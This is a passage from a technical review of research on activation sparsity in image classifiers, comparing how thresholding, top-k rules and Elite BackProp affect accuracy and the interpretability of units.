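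The L1 column is harder to interpret. Kurtz and colleagues used Georgiadis's own settings on ResNet-18 and gained 2 points of sparsity, where he had reported 11. The sparsity reported for the standard network also differs, with 39% zeros in one paper and 53% in the other, although both took the network from the PyTorch library. They probably counted different sets of activations. Sparsity levels are therefore not comparable between the papers, and the evidence that the Hoyer penalty outperforms L1 comes from Kurtz and colleagues' own runs.

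Neither paper examined what any channel responded to. Kurtz and colleagues measured running time, which for a batch of 64 images on ResNet-18 was 61 milliseconds, compared with 113 for a standard industrial program. Their experiments can show how many activations a classifier can do without, but not whether it is easier to name what the remaining ones respond to. The retraining changed the weights, so it could have made the channels more or less specific. Comparing Network Dissection scores before and after retraining would have been a simple way to find out.

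One of their side experiments suggests that some of the added zeros would not help. They gave each channel of ResNet-18 its own threshold instead of one per layer, which raised sparsity by only about 2 more points. About 30% of the channels could not tolerate a higher threshold than the rest of their layer. Another 10% or so mattered so little that they could be removed entirely. Silencing such a channel on every picture raises average sparsity without changing what the other channels mean.

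### The limit beyond which retraining fails

Kurtz and colleagues found that retraining restored a network's full accuracy up to a certain activation threshold, which differed from layer to layer, but that the network did not recover above it. They had expected to be able to trade accuracy for sparsity gradually, as researchers usually can when they prune weights. They concluded that there was little point in fine-tuning a network beyond these limits.

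They could not establish the cause, but conjectured that a high threshold breaks the flow of information through the layer in both directions. The hard threshold makes this plausible. A unit just below the threshold has zero gradient, because a very slight change in its input leaves its output at 0. Retraining therefore gets no signal that a small increase would switch the unit on at full strength. If most units in a layer are below the threshold, little information reaches the later layers and few gradients reach the weights that need to change.

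The other possible cause is missing information, which a better training method could not restore. *VARA* (Dang, He and Li, 2026) provides some evidence that training is at fault. It trained networks with a shifted ReLU, which has no jump, instead of adding a threshold afterwards. VGG11 lost 1.2 points of accuracy at 93% zeros on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 lost 2.4 points at 82% on CIFAR-100, and ResNet-34 lost 1.5 points at 83% on Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy mostly declined steadily as the threshold rose. These datasets are easier than the full ImageNet, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the sharp limit comes partly from adding hard thresholds to a finished network.

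How sharp the limit is also remains uncertain. In the search, a network counted as lost if it had not recovered after one pass of retraining. Kurtz and colleagues state that longer retraining did not help either, but they give no accuracies for networks beyond the limit. Accuracy may have collapsed in those networks, or it may have stayed only one or two points lower, which might be acceptable for many uses, including interpretation.

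A more recent experiment did find a steep drop, though in networks that were sparse during training. Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, imposed different levels of sparsity on four architectures, including ResNet-18 and a small language model. They scaled each result so that the best one for each architecture and method was 1, and fitted the curve

$$\hat a(s)=0.978-0.635\,s^{16.72},$$

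where s is the activation sparsity. Compared with no sparsity at all, the curve is 0.002 lower at 70% zeros, 0.015 lower at 80% and 0.11 lower at 90%. It explains only 57% of the variation in the results, mainly because the drop comes at different points in different architectures. Skip connections postponed it. At 95% sparsity a simple fully connected network was at chance, 10%, while the same network with a skip connection still reached 27%.

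Kurtz and colleagues often saw a slight gain in accuracy at low thresholds, but Dang and colleagues saw almost none with the shifted ReLU. Only ResNet-34 improved, marginally, and only at their lowest threshold. They found a clearer gain in networks whose activations can only be 0 or 1. Accuracy in these networks peaked at a threshold of about 0.3 and was still 0.2 to 0.5 points above the starting level when 85% to 91% of activations were zero. However, the threshold in such a network only determines which units count as active, because the 0-or-1 rule has already removed any fine differences in strength.

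### Why larger networks tolerate more zeros

Doubling the width of ResNet-50 raised the sparsity it could tolerate from 65% to 81%. Kurtz and colleagues suggest that classifying an image requires only a limited set of features. If so, the number of active units should stay about the same as the network widens, and their share should fall.

A rough calculation supports this. PyTorch's double-width network, *wide_resnet50_2*, has twice as many channels only in the inner layers of each block. In the last block, the inner layers have 1,024 channels instead of 512, while the outer layers still have 2,048. If the network-wide averages hold for these inner channels, about 241 of the 512 would be active at any position in the ordinary network before thresholding, and 430 of the 1,024 in the wide one. After thresholding, the numbers would be 179 and 195, so most of the extra activity in the wide network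 was dispensable.

The same calculation shows why a higher percentage of zeros does not necessarily make a network easier to interpret. The wide network at 81% sparsity has slightly more active inner channels to explain than the ordinary network at 65%, and twice as many inner channels in total to name.

Studies of transformers support part of this account. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) also found higher sparsity in wider models, and suggests that a model needs some minimum number of units to perform well, after which each additional unit helps less. But the number of active units does not stay constant by itself. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022), wider versions of the language model T5 had more active units, although these were a smaller percentage of the total. The same was probably true of the ResNets before thresholding.

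Widening a network does not always have this effect. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports that five-layer convolutional networks and ResNet-18s did not become sparser as they widened, perhaps because all of them were fairly narrow. That study measured the zeros that arise naturally, not how many more a network could tolerate. In the ImageNet experiments, depth helped almost as much as width. ResNet-101, which has ordinary width and about twice as many layers as ResNet-50, reached 79%. The benefit may come from spare capacity of either kind, but with only one network of each size, the data cannot separate the two effects.

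### Newer architectures

Many recent image classifiers use a smooth function called GELU instead of ReLU. GELU turns an input of −2 into about −0.05, whereas ReLU turns it into 0, so almost none of GELU's outputs are exactly zero. Shvetsov and colleagues replaced GELU with ReLU in trained networks and fine-tuned them for one pass through the training images. In MaxViT-Tiny, an ImageNet classifier that combines convolutions with the attention layers of a transformer, the share of these functions' outputs that were zero rose from 1.5% to 74%, and accuracy fell from 70.30% to 70.15%. In a ResNet, the share rose from 8% to 58%, and accuracy fell from 94.03% to 93.05%.

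The conversion changed MaxViT-Tiny less than it might seem, because about 70% of the inputs to GELU were already negative and the conversion mostly replaced numbers near zero with zero. Shvetsov and colleagues recommend converting a trained network over training with ReLU from the start, but their results are mixed. When trained with ReLU throughout, MaxViT-Tiny reached 69.6%, which is worse than its converted version, while the ResNet reached 93.8%, which is better than its converted version.

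Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, object that Kurtz and colleagues' method requires an elaborate search for thresholds. They instead modify transformers before training so that more zeros emerge as the network learns. They report a relative improvement of at least 36% in sparsity during inference over an unmodified transformer, on ImageNet and on a language task.

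Chua, Pan and Jain (2024), in *Post-Training Statistical Calibration for Higher Activation Sparsity*, threshold activations without retraining the network. They run a small sample of data through a trained transformer and record the absolute sizes of the activations entering a layer. To set 30% of the activations to zero, they place the threshold at the 30th percentile of these sizes. This works poorly after GELU, because the most common activation there is often not zero. They correct for this by subtracting the most common value from every activation before thresholding and adding a constant to the next layer to compensate. In the language model MPT-7B, the correction raised the sparsity of one group of layers from 12.7% to 57.4% for the same 1% relative loss of performance, and they also report a substantial gain in a vision transformer. After this correction, a zero means that a unit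 is close to its most common value, so it does not show that the unit's feature is absent from the image.

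## Experiments that train networks to keep only their largest activations

Researchers can also apply a top-k rule during training, so that the network's features develop under the limit instead of adjusting to it later. On CIFAR-10, this reduced accuracy by about 1 point or less when every layer kept 20% of its activations, and by 3 to 5 points when every layer kept 10%. In another experiment, networks with one sparse layer were slightly more accurate than standard networks on ten categories from ImageNet. Two further studies give reasons to doubt that sparsity itself improves accuracy.

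### k-winners-take-all

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) replaced every ReLU in several networks with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest of a layer's N outputs, whichever channel or position they come from. The kept share γ is the same in every layer, and k is γN rounded down. For example, a layer with 64 channels of 32×32 positions has 65,536 outputs, so a kept share of 10% leaves 6,553 of them.

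This training was meant to defend classifiers against adversarial examples, which are pictures that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) defeated the defence with better attacks, which cut accuracy to 0.16% or less. The accuracy figures for unaltered pictures remain valid.

Networks that keep 20% or less learn slowly, because each picture uses a small part of the network and different pictures use different parts. To reach 10%, Xiao and colleagues therefore trained a network at 20% for 50 passes through the images and then lowered the share by half a percentage point every two passes. That makes about 90 passes in total, against 80 for the standard networks. They obtained these accuracies:

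| Network and images | ReLU | 20% kept | 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92.9% | 91.7% | 89.3% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 93.3% | 90.5% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 92.7% | 88.6% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 95.1% | 93.8% | 92.6% |

Xiao and colleagues also started from a network that kept only 20% of its activations and lowered that share further. They report that accuracy on CIFAR barely changed until about 10% remained and then fell drastically. "Barely" understates the change, because in their table going from 20% to 10% lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by another 2.4 to 4.1 points. Accuracy seems to decline gently over that range and steeply below it.

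The steep part begins at a higher share of zeros than the average of about 70% that Shvetsov and colleagues found. One likely reason is that their average includes simple networks without skip connections. In some networks, they also used a different rule, which subtracts a chosen percentile of the pre-activations before the ReLU. Subtracting the 80th percentile, for example, sets 80% of the outputs to zero. This fixes the share of zeros, as top-k does, but it also shrinks the remaining outputs, as the shifted ReLU does.

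Accuracy also depends on how a network selects which activations to keep, even at the same sparsity. Xiao and colleagues tested an older rule that divides a layer into small groups and keeps only the largest activation in each. With the same 20% kept, ResNet-18 reached 84.6% accuracy instead of 91.7%, and the other two networks lost 5 and 7 points compared with ReLU. The rule keeps one activation from every group, even if all of them are weak, and discards the rest, even if several are strong.

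### Why these networks train successfully

The runaway variance that made Price and colleagues' unclipped networks fail is less of a danger under top-k, which keeps the same number of units however widely the pre-activations are spread. Doubling every input doubles every output, so the variance map is a straight line, as for an ordinary ReLU. Xiao and colleagues' networks also used batch normalisation, which the theory leaves out.

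Top-k has a jump, like the hard threshold, because a tiny change in the input can replace one surviving unit with another. Xiao and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why this does little harm in training. In a wide enough layer with random weights, any two pictures in a training set activate completely separate sets of units, unless one is a brighter copy of the other. In real networks the sets overlap somewhat, but a small change to the weights still switches units for only a few pictures at a time, so the average error over all pictures changes almost smoothly.

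A layer that matched the theorem exactly would be useless for interpretation, because two pictures of dogs would have no active unit in common and so no unit would represent dogs. Training would have to make similar pictures activate some of the same units, and accuracy alone can't show whether it did. Xiao and colleagues did not examine what the units responded to, though later researchers used their rule as a baseline for Elite BackProp, a method meant to produce interpretable units.

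### Top-k within each channel

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, applied top-k to each channel separately. Their rule compares the positions within a channel and keeps those with the largest absolute activations. Suppose a layer has three channels of four positions each, and both versions of top-k keep a quarter of the activations:

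| Channel | Activations | Top-k over the layer | Top-k in each channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5, 4, 3, 0.1 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 5, 0, 0, 0 |
| Grass | 1, 2, 0.5, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 0 |
| Wheel | 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0.3 |

The layer-wide rule sets the grass and wheel channels to zero. The per-channel rule keeps some activations in all three channels, including a faint response to wheels that may mean nothing. It limits where in a picture each channel is active but not how many channels are active, so it would do little to help explain a decision by a handful of channels.

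Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on two separate sets of ten ImageNet categories. They added a single top-k layer after the network's second block, kept 20% of each channel there, and trained for 50 passes. They ran each experiment three times. They also tested the networks on restyled pictures, in which a program had replaced the original textures and colours with the style of an unrelated image while the correct label stayed the same. The averages were:

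| Network | Set 1 | Set 1, restyled | Set 2 | Set 2, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.8% | 49.3% | 81.3% | 52.4% |
| Top-k | 89.4% | 55.4% | 83.4% | 59.7% |
| Top-k with averaged values | 84.9% | 56.8% | 75.5% | 53.1% |

On ordinary pictures, the sparse networks gained 1.6 and 2.1 points. The second gain is not much larger than the variation between runs, which was 1.7 points for the standard network. These results are good evidence that the one sparse layer didn't reduce accuracy, but weaker evidence that it improved it. The gains on restyled pictures, 6.1 and 7.3 points, are harder to attribute to chance, but Li and colleagues chose categories with visually distinctive shapes, which may have favoured a network that relies less on texture.

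### Positions and magnitudes

*Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) distinguishes three kinds of information in a convolutional layer: which filters respond, how strongly, and where. The last row of the table comes from an experiment that removed part of the information about strength. After applying top-k, Li and colleagues replaced the surviving activations in each channel with their average. If a channel kept a 6 and a 2, both became 4. The next layer then received the active positions and a single strength for each channel.

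On ordinary pictures, this made the networks 4.5 and 7.9 points less accurate than plain top-k, and also less accurate than the standard networks. The differences in strength within a channel were therefore useful for classification. But the positions must also carry a lot of information, since the networks still reached 84.9% and 75.5% accuracy.

Li and colleagues conclude that the positions of the activations matter more than their exact values for recognising shape. Averaging the values did not reduce accuracy on restyled pictures in the first set of categories, which supports this conclusion, but in the second set it erased almost the whole gain, from 59.7% back to 53.1%. Li and colleagues also overstate how much data the averaging removes, putting the reduction at about a thousandfold. A map of active positions needs one bit per position, where an activation usually takes 32, so the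 reduction is closer to thirtyfold.

When Network Dissection labels a channel, it also ignores differences in activation strength within the area it marks. Keeping those differences raised accuracy by several points here, so a label that fits the marked area well can still leave out something the classifier uses.

### Shape bias and interpretability

Li and colleagues interpret the gains on restyled pictures as shape bias, a tendency to recognise objects by shape instead of texture. The usual test shows a network pictures that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as an airplane with the texture of clocks. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the size of the test as 1,280 pictures in 16 categories. If a network names the shape $n_s$ times and the texture $n_t$ times, then

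$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

When Li and colleagues added top-k to AlexNet and VGG-16 without retraining them, the networks' shape bias rose to match or exceed that of the best vision transformers. But the formula for shape bias ignores every picture for which the network names neither the shape's category nor the texture's. A network that names 20 shapes and 80 textures has a shape bias of 0.2. If top-k makes it miss 50 of those textures and it recognises no more shapes, its shape bias doubles to 0.4.

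The test pictures are also imperfect. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that their textures carry colour and pieces of outline. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), scores rose when the experimenters removed the background texture, although the shapes stayed the same.

Some of the same researchers later found that a network can recognize objects in restyled pictures without using the objects' overall shape. In *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023), Wen, Li and colleagues showed networks an original picture and two versions with the parts scrambled, and measured how often the networks picked the original as the odd one out. Guessing would be right a third of the time. People were right 85.5% of the time and a standard ResNet-50 69.4%, but one trained on restyled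 pictures was right 52.6% of the time, even though it had the highest shape bias of the models tested. Networks trained with restyled pictures often relied on a small detail that survives restyling, such as an owl's eye. The gains in Li and colleagues' table could have a similar cause.

Shape bias, even if measured perfectly, would not show how interpretable a network is, because it depends only on the network's answers and not on what any unit represents. In the rotation experiment by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, for example, shape bias would have stayed the same even though most of the concepts no longer had a unit that detected them. A unit that responds to texture is also not necessarily hard to interpret. Network Dissection counts "striped" as a concept just as it counts "dog", so a network that relied less on texture might have fewer nameable units.

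Li and colleagues present pictures that bear more directly on interpretability. In a network that generates images, the positions that top-k kept gradually merged during training into connected regions that looked like parts of objects. They suggest that each kept position has more influence on the error, so training pushes positions with different meanings apart. This would be a real benefit if it also happened in classifiers, but it is only a visual impression, as they did not score the regions against labelled parts.

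### Sparse features in a single layer

Rigamonti, Lepetit and colleagues (2014), in *On the Relevance of Sparsity for Image Classification*, separated two questions that the experiments above combine: whether sparsity helps a system to learn good filters, and whether its activations should be sparse when it classifies a picture. They used a single layer of filters, followed by pooling and a separate classifier. To learn the filters $f_j$, they looked for filters and activation maps $t_i^j$ that could rebuild each training picture $x_i$ with little activity:

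$$\min_{f,t}\;\sum_i\left(\Big\lVert x_i-\sum_j f_j * t_i^j\Big\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_j\lVert t_i^j\rVert_1\right).$$

The star stands for convolution. The first term measures the error in the reconstructed image, and the second is an L1 penalty of strength λ. Filters learned this way gave better accuracy than random or hand-designed ones. But once the filters were fixed, plain convolution worked as well as sparse activations, and strong sparsity severely reduced accuracy.

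On CIFAR-10 pictures with slight random noise, plain convolution was 69.4% accurate. Accuracy fell to 67.1% when 58% of the activations were nonzero and to 54.4% when only 11% were. With strong noise, sparsity raised accuracy from 60.3% to 63.5% when 69% of the activations were nonzero, probably because it removed weak responses caused by the noise. Sparsity did not help when the researchers drew random lines across the pictures instead of adding noise.

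These results seemed to contradict earlier work in which thresholding improved accuracy. Rigamonti and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to redundancy. The earlier system cut each picture into heavily overlapping patches, so its features repeated much of the same information. They applied soft thresholding to several kinds of features from greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures:

| Features | No threshold | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 1 |
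|---|---|---|---|
| 900 filters, overlapping patches | 70.1% | 73.2% | 74.7% |
| 900 filters, separate patches | 46.9% | 42.4% | 40.1% |
| 25 filters, overlapping patches | 54.4% | 53.3% | – |
| 25 filters, convolution | 59.7% | 36.4% | – |

Thresholding helped only when there were both many filters and overlapping patches. The same threshold can remove different shares of activations in different rows, so the sizes of the losses are not comparable, but whether thresholding helped or hurt is still informative. The pattern fits Kurtz and colleagues' finding that wider networks tolerate more zeros.

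The implications for a modern classifier are less clear. Deep networks have hundreds of channels per layer and apply each filter at closely spaced positions, so they are more like the first row than the last. They also learn their filters and classifier together, whereas Rigamonti and colleagues fixed the filters first. Their finding is a good reason not to expect sparsity in general to improve accuracy, but not a reason to expect it to reduce accuracy in a wide ResNet.

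They also found that pooling made the features dense again. If one position in a neighbourhood is active, the pooled value is nonzero even when the rest are zero. A classifier can therefore have very sparse maps and still base its scores on a nonzero total from almost every channel.

### Overfitting

A network overfits when it learns details of its training pictures that do not carry over to new ones. Sparsity might reduce overfitting by limiting what a network can store about each picture. This could explain Li and colleagues' gains, since ten ImageNet categories contain only about 12,000 training pictures.

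*Joint Training Across Multiple Activation Sparsity Regimes* (Wang, 2026) reports a similar gain on CIFAR-10. Wang trained a wide residual network with top-k in every block, gradually lowered the share of activations kept until training accuracy suffered, then reset it to 100% and started again. Two versions of this schedule reached 88.0%, compared with 86.9% for the standard network. Each figure is the best test accuracy from any pass in a single run. Wang also left out the random cropping and flipping that usually limit overfitting, so there was more room for improvement than usual.

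Wang's best results came after the share of activations kept had returned to a fairly high level, which suggests that the benefit came from alternating between sparse and dense training. ReLU already sets many activations to zero, so keeping a high share removes few others. The experiment therefore does not show that a network is more accurate while it is sparse.

Huesmann, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Activation Sparsity on Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that sparse activations accompany overfitting and that discouraging them improves accuracy. They did not count zeros, however. At each position of a layer with D filters, they took the raw responses before ReLU, turned them into probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_D$ with a softmax, and calculated

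$$s=1-\frac{e^{H}}{D},\qquad H=-\sum_{l=1}^{D}p_l\ln p_l.$$

The score s is 0 when all the filters respond equally and close to 0.75 when one of four filters dominates. In a small network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, s jumped shortly before the error on test images began to rise. Larger networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50, showed a similar pattern.

This pattern is hard to interpret because the score depends on the overall size of the responses. For responses of 3, 1, 0 and 0, s is 0.51. Doubling them to 6, 2, 0 and 0 raises s to 0.72, although ReLU gives two zeros out of four in both cases. Responses often grow as a network becomes overconfident about its training pictures, so the score could rise during overfitting without any change in the share of zeros. This might also help explain why batch normalisation, which controls the size of the responses, kept the score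 steady.

Huesmann and colleagues then added a penalty on high values of s. Peak accuracy was 51.2% with the penalty, compared with 38.5% for the same network without it, 40.3% with dropout (which switches off random units during training) and 49.5% with batch normalisation. But the network with the penalty trained for 300 passes and the others for 30. Longer training might have closed the 1.7-point gap for the network with batch normalisation. It is less likely to explain the 12.7-point lead over the unmodified network, which had begun to overfit after about four passes.

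The penalty clearly helped a network with no other protection against overfitting, but this does not mean that exact zeros cause overfitting. Dang and colleagues' ResNet-18 lost little accuracy on CIFAR-100 with most of its activations at zero. The penalty would be a poor choice for interpretability because it rewards filters for responding equally at each position, and Huesmann and colleagues warn that the filters become nearly identical if the penalty is too strong.

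### Differences between the experiments

The studies disagree partly because they changed different things:

| Study | Categories | Where sparsity changed | Share kept | Training | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 | Every ReLU | 20% | Sparse from the start | −0.3 to −1.2 points |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 | Every ReLU | 10% | Lowered gradually from 20% | −3.1 to −4.8 |
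| Li and colleagues | 10 | One layer, within channels | 20% | Sparse throughout | +1.6 and +2.1 |
| Wang | 10 | Every block | Rises and falls | Alternately sparse and dense | +1.1 |
| Rigamonti and colleagues, soft thresholding | 10 | The only feature layer | Varies | Filters fixed beforehand | −23.3 to +4.6 |
| Huesmann and colleagues | 100 | All layers but the last, made less sparse | No fixed share | Penalty throughout | +12.7 |

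The results in the first and third rows probably differ mainly because the networks had different numbers of sparse layers. Li and colleagues made only one layer sparse, so the other layers could compensate, while Xiao and colleagues' networks discarded 80% of the activations at every step. For someone who wants to interpret only the last convolutional layer, making one layer sparse may be enough. But Li and colleagues placed their sparse layer early, where features are simpler, so their result doesn't establish how the same rule would affect accuracy if applied near the output.

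A more serious limitation is that all the top-k networks here were tested on only ten categories. A rule that removes fine differences between activations is likely to reduce accuracy more when there are a thousand. Kurtz and colleagues did test a thousand categories, but they started from standard networks that were already trained, and with ResNet-18 they kept a much larger share of activations than the 10% to 20% that Xiao and colleagues kept.

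## Experiments that measure accuracy and interpretability in the same networks

The top-k experiments measured accuracy but did not score what the units responded to. Three other studies examined both accuracy and interpretability in the same networks. Their methods differ, but in all three, the networks with more interpretable units were about as accurate as standard ones, except in one extreme setting. Two of the results need caution because one study may have given its standard network less training, and another judged its classifiers' units from selected examples.

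### Keeping the largest contributions to each score

Sun and colleagues published the earliest of the three studies in 2019. Of the 512 products of weight and activation, $W_i^cX_i$, that make up the score of a category $c$ in a standard ResNet-18, their rule keeps only the K largest:

$$S_c=\max_{R}\;\sum_i R_i\,W_i^cX_i,\qquad R_i\in\{0,1\},\quad \sum_i R_i\le K.$$

Each $R_i$ is a switch that includes or excludes one product, and the maximum selects the switches that give the highest score. Suppose a network has four channels, K is 2 and the category is "canal":

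| Channel | Activation | Weight for "canal" | Product | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Boat | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Tree | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | No |
| Sofa | 1.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | No |

The standard score is 2.0 + 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 2.5. With K = 2, it is 2.0 + 0.9 = 2.9. An ordinary top-k rule would have kept water and tree because they have the two largest activations, even though tree adds only 0.2 to the canal score. The new rule also drops sofa, which counts against a canal in the standard network. The maximum never includes a negative product, because that would lower the score, so every explanation consists of a few things that count in favour of the category.

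The rule also affects learning. A product outside the K largest has no influence on the score, so training adjusts only the weights that the network used for the picture. Sun and colleagues prove that a closely related procedure converges at the same rate as ordinary training, but their theorem does not guarantee that the resulting network is accurate.

They measured that directly, in networks that differed only in the final layer:

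| ResNet-18 | Places365, top-1 | Places365, top-5 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.69% | 83.78% | 95.10% |
| K = 1 | 27.83% | 57.56% | 95.02% |
| K = 5 | 53.60% | 84.15% | 95.12% |
| K = 10 | 53.64% | 84.06% | 95.22% |
| K = 25 | 53.87% | 84.25% | 95.04% |
| K = 50 | 53.58% | 84.91% | 95.06% |
| K = 100 | 53.81% | 83.92% | 95.12% |

Top-1 accuracy on Places365 stays within 0.2 points of the standard network's when K is 5 or more. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so they do not show which K is best. According to the paper's text, K = 25 and K = 50 beat the standard network, but according to its table, K = 25 and K = 100 do. Accuracy was also similar in a larger network, ResNet-50, which reached 55.00% with K = 25 and 54.74% without the rule.

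### Why one contribution is enough for ten categories but not for 365

With K = 1, accuracy falls by almost 26 points on Places365 but barely changes on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it may come from the arithmetic of the final layer.

When K is 1, each category's score is a single product. Suppose "canal" and "harbour" both depend on the water channel, with weights of 0.5 and 0.4. Whenever water supplies the largest product for both, the canal score is 1.25 times the harbour score. "Harbour" can never beat "canal" using that channel, so it needs another channel of its own. With 512 channels and 10 categories, there are about 51 channels per category, enough for each category to have several, such as one for dogs' faces and one for dogs seen from the side, but with 365 categories there are only 1.4 channels per category.

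A larger K removes this restriction because categories can share channels as long as each uses a different combination. "Canal" could use the channels for water and stone walls, and "harbour" the channels for water and masts. With 512 channels there are 130,816 possible pairs, far more than the network needs.

A shortage of channels can't fully explain the loss of accuracy at K = 1, since 512 channels are enough to give each of the 365 categories its own. Training probably adds to the difficulty. With K = 1, the gradient from each category's score reaches only one channel per picture, so if a category starts out attached to an unsuitable channel, training provides little information about which other channel would work better. Sun and colleagues did not test K = 2, 3 or 4, so it is unclear how sharply accuracy falls between K = 5 and K = 1.

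### Network Dissection scores and shorter explanations

Sun and colleagues used Network Dissection to score the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of the Places365 networks. They compared the average overlap (IoU) per channel, whereas Bau, Zhou and colleagues had counted the concepts that have a detector. Smaller values of K gave higher scores, so K = 5 gave the most interpretable channels of the settings they compared. Its accuracy was 0.09 points below that of the standard network.

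This result is more informative than a higher share of zeros would be. The rule only determines which activations in that layer count towards each score and sets none of them to zero, so the higher overlap must come from a change in what the channels learned to respond to.

At K = 5, about 99% of the final layer's weights were also smaller than 0.001 in absolute value. The layer has 512 × 365 = 186,880 weights, so roughly 1,870 were larger than that, or about five per category. The rule can choose a different five channels for each picture of a canal, but it seems to have chosen much the same five for most pictures in a category. A likely cause is weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight whose product is never among the K largest receives no other update, so it shrinks toward zero.

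On CIFAR-10, networks with K = 1 and K = 5 also had much sparser final layers than a network that Sun and colleagues trained with an L1 penalty on that layer, at nearly the same accuracy. However, this sparsity is in the weights, and Sun and colleagues do not report the share of activations that are zero. Their networks therefore cannot be compared on activation sparsity with those of Kurtz and colleagues or Xiao and colleagues.

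The short lists make decisions easier to follow. In the K = 5 network, more than 95% of the categories can be described with at most five concepts. "Canal", for instance, depends on channels that Network Dissection labelled water, dam, castle and sea. For a picture of a stadium, the main channels were labelled baseball stadium and football field. The standard network's explanation for the same picture included the concepts toilet and bakery.

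A clearly labelled channel does not always help explain the network's answer. The three most important channels for "airplane cabin" were labelled airplane cabin, cockpit and laundromat. The laundromat channel had an IoU of 0.19, well above the cut-off of 0.04 and as high as the cockpit channel's. It may respond to a shape that cabins and laundromats share, such as rows of round openings, but the label would still puzzle someone who wanted to know why the network answered "airplane cabin".

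Sun and colleagues also report that fewer than five concepts accounted for about 98% of a decision, while a separate method for explaining standard networks left 45% unexplained. Most of this difference follows from the rule, because when a score is the sum of at most five products, five channels account for all of it, whether or not anyone can name them. The Network Dissection scores are stronger evidence because the rule doesn't guarantee them.

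The main experiments changed only the final layer, though Sun and colleagues report consistent results for inner layers in an appendix. Even so, the figures above are weak evidence of how accurate a network would be if it were sparse throughout, because each layer would lose information that the next might need.

### Elite BackProp

In *Elite BackProp*, Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi (2021) tried to make each category depend on a small group of channels by penalising all the others. Their method changes only the training loss and adds no threshold or top-k rule to the network.

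During training, the method keeps a running total $D_j^c$ of how active each channel $j$ has been on pictures of category $c$. The K channels with the highest totals are the category's elite. For a picture $i$ of category $c_i$, the penalty is

$$R=\sum_i\sum_j \pi_{j,c_i}A_{ij},\qquad \pi_{j,c}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } j \text{ is in the elite of } c\\ D_j^c/D_{(K)}^c & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

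Here $A_{ij}$ is the channel's average activation over all positions in the picture, and $D_{(K)}^c$ is the total of the lowest-ranked elite channel. Suppose K is 2 and four channels have totals of 100, 80, 60 and 8 for "highway". The first two are the elite and are not penalized. The third has a penalty weight of 60/80 = 0.75 and the fourth 8/80 = 0.1. The weight is therefore largest for channels that narrowly missed the elite, which tends to widen the gap between the elite and the rest.

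A channel can belong to the elite of several categories. For example, trees appear along forest roads, highways and streets, so one tree channel can serve all three. Kasioumis and colleagues wanted categories to share channels because a separate tree channel for each category would give a person more channels to name.

They used VGG-16, pretrained on ImageNet, and two small image datasets. One has three kinds of road scene, with 10,444 training images and 3,054 test images. The other has six kinds of animal from the Pascal collection, with 3,341 training images and 1,399 test images. They first trained only the last layer for 50 passes. Then they applied the penalty to the last convolutional layer, which has 512 channels, and trained the whole network for another 100 passes. They repeated this with four other methods of producing sparse activations.

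To measure interpretability, they extracted rules from each network:

1. They counted a channel as active in a picture if its average activation was more than one standard deviation above its mean over all pictures.
2. They trained a decision tree to predict the network's answer from the list of active and inactive channels.
3. They read each path through the tree as a rule, such as "if channels A and C are active and B is not, the answer is highway".

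Each channel that appears in the rules is an atom, so fewer atoms mean fewer channels for a person to name. Fidelity is the share of pictures for which the rules give the same answer as the network.

The results are averages of three runs. The sparsity columns use the Hoyer measure, which is 0 when all activations are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero.

| Method | Road: accuracy | Road: sparsity | Road: atoms | Pascal: accuracy | Pascal: sparsity | Pascal: atoms |
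|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.46% | 0.56 | 44 | 86.49% | 0.45 | 54 |
| Elite BackProp | 89.47% | 0.93 | 12 | 89.2% | 0.86 | 26 |
| Low-average penalty | 88.93% | 0.93 | 19 | 87.92% | 0.73 | 42 |
| Duty Cycle | 89.16% | 0.74 | 28 | 87.53% | 0.62 | 44 |
| k-winners-take-all | 89.32% | 0.64 | 31 | 91.92% | 0.48 | 48 |
| Sparseout | 89.03% | 0.63 | 36 | 92.2% | 0.49 | 39 |

The low-average penalty pushes each unit's average activation towards a small target. Duty Cycle is a top-k rule that favours units that have not been active recently, and Sparseout is a variant of dropout.

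Elite BackProp needed by far the fewest atoms on both collections, and its rules were also more faithful. They matched the network's answer for 90% of the road scenes, compared with 82% for the standard network's rules, and for 73% of the animal pictures, compared with 58%. Elite BackProp's rules still disagreed with its network on more than a quarter of the animal pictures.

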